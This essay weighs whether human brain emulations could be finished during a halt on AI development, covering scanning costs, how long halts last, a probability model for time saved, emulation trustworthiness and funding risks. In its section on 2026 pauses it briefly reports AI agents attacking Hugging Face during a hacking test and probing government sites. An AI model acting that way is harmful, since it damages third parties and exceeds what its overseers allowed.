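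Pausing AI to build emulations first also requires a fast way to build them. One candidate is the expansion-microscopy plan that Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented in *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines @ WBE Workshop 2023* (2023). He discussed it with Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and Anders Sandberg in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023). He calls it the first concrete plan he has seen that might produce human uploads "before 2040, maybe even faster, given unlimited funding".

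The host presents emulation as an alternative to slowing AI down. OpenAI was then trying to build an automated alignment researcher, whereas emulation would "simply" run human alignment researchers faster. But many current forecasts put AGI before 2040, so without a halt to AI development, researchers emulated in 2040 would probably come too late.

Running emulated researchers faster would also achieve less than it might seem. One percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulated people. At five times human speed, they would do the work of about 100 living researchers, and hiring 100 researchers is much easier. A halt might free more chips, but the main case for emulated people has to rest on their values, or on making them smarter, rather than on how much work they could do.

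Supporters add that emulated people would make humans less powerless beside AI, and would reduce the demand for AI by doing some of the same jobs. Both arguments assume cheap emulations, and nobody expects emulations to be cheap at first. Supporters also argue that emulated people, living on servers, would fear being copied or enslaved, so they would want governments to keep track of large computers, which would also make secret AI projects easier to find. But a halt would need such monitoring from the start, long before there were any emulated people to demand it.

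### Whether the permitted AI could do enough

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* ranks the steps in brain emulation by how soon AI could take them over. Software that traces neurons comes first and was already speeding up the work in 2017. Next come models of how a mapped nervous system behaves, then microscopes that image selectively to use less light, and then the engineering of the microscopes themselves. Managing microscope factories and repairs is the hardest step to automate. According to the discussion, it would take AI close to a superintelligence that could maintain a fleet of robots without people.

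A halt well below that level would therefore leave most of the physical work to humans, and might also leave them the hardest thinking. When a brain model disagrees with an experiment, AI assistants could check the simulation, the scan and the recordings for mistakes simultaneously. If they found none, somebody would have to work out what everyone had overlooked. One participant worried that a project might instead keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data, and in 2023 saw no sign that AI short of AGI could find what was overlooked. AI has since become much better at research, but this task still requires broad scientific judgement, and an AI with that judgement would be hard to permit under a halt.

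The later governments halted AI, the more it could help with emulation, but the more dangerous the existing systems would be. Governments could reduce this tradeoff by still allowing narrow tools, since software that only traces neurons can't plan a cyberattack. But narrow tools would be of little help in managing factories or finding an unknown gap in a theory.

Some of the work depends more on money than on AI. One estimate in the discussion is that scanning a human brain in ten years would take 600,000 light microscopes costing $120 billion. At the speed LICONN's developers reached in 2025, the scan would take about 900,000 microscope-years instead of the 6 million in that estimate. Another estimate in the discussion is $3 billion for an X-ray scan, which would pay for 300 synchrotron beamlines. It assumes that X-ray imaging becomes ten times as fast. It also assumes that a neuron's shape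 reveals which receptors it has, because X-rays can distinguish very few molecular labels. One participant was about 70 percent confident that reading the proteins in neurons' membranes would be a serious obstacle.

When asked what he would do with $1 billion, Dalrymple listed projects that people could begin without advanced AI. He would fund several ways of labelling membrane proteins, a synchrotron beamline for brains, better organoids, and robotic assembly lines for microscopes. He would also finish emulating the worm.

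Even with all this under way, emulation would take much longer than the year or so in the fastest schedule, because that schedule assumes superintelligent AI, which a halt would forbid. If the permitted AI were close to AGI, five to ten years might be enough. If it were no better than today's, the wait could be much closer to the decades in forecasts that assume no AGI.

### Whether a halt would last

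No pause in AI development has lasted anywhere near five years. The nearest precedents are the pauses of 2026, which each covered only part of one company's work. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

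OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This condition is closer to what the plan needs than a fixed two-week pause. But competitors did not stop, and on 30 September 9to5Google reported a new frontier model from Google in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

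The calls to slow AI in autumn 2026 also propose much less than a halt. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) that OpenAI's Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

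Governments have gone no further. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Any treaty would require such talks first, but neither government has proposed stopping AI development.

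Rodriguez and Cox describe a more ambitious proposal from 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the two countries make a verified deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Fourteen years could be enough for emulation. However, the scenario describes what its writers think should happen, and the time would be used to solve alignment and spread AI's power more widely.

Emulation would also make a pause harder to enforce. A treaty would probably restrict large clusters of AI chips, because they are easier to find than software. Running one emulated person takes roughly 20,000 of those chips, so the treaty would need an exemption for emulation, and a government could secretly train AI on an exempt cluster.

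### What finishing sooner would be worth

If a halt might collapse at any time, finishing emulation a little sooner could mean finishing before the halt ends. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, includes a simple way to estimate how often that small speedup would matter. Suppose the halt has the same chance h of ending each month, and emulation takes T months from the start of the halt. The chance that the halt lasts long enough is e^(−hT).

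If earlier research saves D months, that chance rises to e^(−h(T − D)). For a small D, the increase is about:

hD × e^(−hT)

The first part, hD, is the chance that the halt ends during the months saved. The second is the chance that it lasts until roughly then. Saving time helps only if both happen, so it matters little when the halt is very fragile or very secure. The increase is largest, at D/(eT), when h = 1/T, which means that the average halt lasts as long as the project.

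The memo's author uses a build time of 12 months and assumes that $100 million of early funding would save 0.3 months, or about nine days. The largest possible gain is then 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percentage points:

| Average length of the halt | Chance that it outlasts a 12-month project | Gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9 points |
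| 5 years | 82% | 0.4 points |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1 points |

The saving is so small because the author expects later AI to redo most of what researchers learn before AGI. If AGI were ten years away, for example, all the field's work until then would save only two months, and $100 million would be about 15 percent of its spending.

These assumptions fit a world with extremely capable AI better than one that has halted it. With weaker AI, the project would take longer, but people's earlier work would also be harder to replace. Funding might then save a year. The next table assumes that the average halt lasts as long as the project, which is close to the best case for early funding when the saving is a small part of the project:

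| Build time | Gain from saving 0.3 months | Gain from saving a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 points | 63 points |
| 5 years | 0.2 points | 8 points |
| 10 years | 0.1 points | 4 points |

The 63 points in the top row come from the exact formula, because a year is too large for the approximation. The top row is for a project that has already finished when the halt begins, so even a very short halt would be long enough. Nothing suggests that early funding could achieve this. The 8 points for a five-year project are more realistic and still over 40 times the gain from saving nine days.

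In the five-year case, the halt would still probably collapse too soon. For it to have an 80 percent chance of lasting five years, its chance of ending in any given month would have to be below 0.4 percent. It would also have to continue after the first emulation ran, because the emulated people would need time to do their work.

Assuming that a treaty has a constant chance of ending is a simplification. The treaty might become more secure as inspectors gained experience, or less secure as cheaper chips and better algorithms made secret projects easier. In the second case, time saved near the end would be worth more than the tables show.

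### Whether emulated people would be trustworthy

An emulation finished in time would help only if people could rely on it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* doubts that they could, because slightly wrong update rules might leave an emulation "effectively drunk or insane". The memo's examples of small chemical changes with large effects include antidepressants that change emotional processing and a one-unit difference in the enzyme COMT that it links to cognitive style.

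The examples don't fully support that conclusion. Millions of people take antidepressants without becoming untrustworthy, so a change in mood or personality need not damage someone's values. But an error in an emulation could have a larger effect than any common drug. It could also push the emulation into a state that no living brain can enter, and doctors would have no experience of what such a mind might do.

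One way to prevent this kind of drift is to leave out long-term learning. The host of the 2023 discussion recalls Dalrymple saying that an upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. Operators could restart such an emulation from the same saved state every morning and give it notes on its earlier work. Its character would stay fixed, but a researcher who could not learn over the long term would be poorly suited to a problem that no one else has solved.

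Pressure to finish before a halt collapsed would encourage another shortcut, letting machine learning fill in whatever researchers had not measured. Thiergart considered an extreme version, a large AI network trained to predict brain activity. She worried that it might match human thinking in familiar situations but work differently inside, and so behave unpredictably in new ones. The same could be true of any part of an emulation that researchers trained to give the right output without copying the mechanism. The more they relied on this method, the less reason there would be to trust the result as a human mind.

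Another participant was more hopeful, because people know the signs that a human mind is going wrong. Researchers could also test whether an emulation's responses had the same causes as a living brain's. That would be a much better test than conversation, but it would take time, and a fragile pause might end before they finished.

Even a perfect copy of a good person would face temptations that nobody has faced before. It could copy itself, run faster than everyone around it, and perhaps increase its own intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want people smarter than any now alive, so they would need to enhance a faithful copy after making it. Making someone much smarter would change a brain far more than a drug does. Emulating many people and enhancing them slowly together would reduce the danger that one of them gained too much power, but it would require many more scans, each of which destroys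 a brain.

The memo's author argues that developers will have tested and studied AI systems much more thoroughly than any emulation, and so may have better reasons to trust them. This is persuasive if alignment research is going fairly well, but someone who shares MIRI's pessimism would see it differently. An emulated person with even odds of being trustworthy looks like a great improvement if AI alignment has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, and an unnecessary risk if it has a 90 percent chance. Much of the disagreement about emulated people is therefore about how likely AI alignment is to succeed.

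### Whether to fund the research now

Anyone who expects a halt to AI development has a reason to fund emulation before the halt starts. Training neuroscientists and building laboratories takes years, so a field that began only after the halt started could still be preparing for most of its duration.

The main objection is that the research could speed up AI. AI companies could use partial discoveries about the brain immediately, while an emulation would do nothing for safety until it was nearly complete. A project that stopped halfway might therefore leave the world worse off. Keeping the findings secret would be difficult in a project involving thousands of people and many laboratories.

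Mapping the brain's wiring may be safer to fund than research on how the brain learns. A map of the cortex would mostly record the results of learning, much as the parameters of a trained AI network do, and would reveal little about the rules that produced them. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem could reveal more, because they contain hundreds of specialised circuits. Some of those circuits probably underlie social instincts such as compassion, so understanding them might help people design AI with similar motives. A finished human map would also let emulation follow sooner once researchers discovered how the brain learns. But if the map left out molecules that turned out to matter, they would need another scan.

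The memo's author thinks the danger of speeding up AI is very small. An appendix, which Claude mostly wrote, assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 percent of a year, so the money would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days.

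That estimate treats emulation research as ordinary neuroscience. A programme aimed at the brain's learning rules could matter much more than its share of spending suggests, since hardly anyone else is working on them. It would also help emulation the most, so funders can't easily get the benefit without the risk.

Even 0.8 days may not be negligible compared with the benefit. The author gives emulations a 10 percent chance of being useful in principle and, if they are, a 10 percent chance that politics permits a halt. If both were true, having emulations in time would cut the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The author also reduces the maximum gain of 0.9 points to 0.3, because the halt is unlikely to be exactly the ideal length. Multiplying these guesses implies that $100 million would lower the risk by 0.0003 percentage points.

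Suppose an extra year to prepare for advanced AI would lower the risk by 0.14 percentage points. Losing 0.8 days of preparation would then raise the risk by 0.0003 points, which would cancel the whole benefit of early funding. Many people who worry about AI would say an extra year lowers the risk by much more, so on the memo's numbers early funding could easily do more harm than good.

If early funding saved a full year on a five-year project, the benefit would be about 0.008 percentage points, and an extra year of preparation would have to lower the risk by nearly 4 points to outweigh it. The case for early funding therefore depends mainly on whether $100 million could bring emulation forward by about a year. That is most plausible if the AI available during a halt leaves much of the work to people, but then the halt would have to last for many years.
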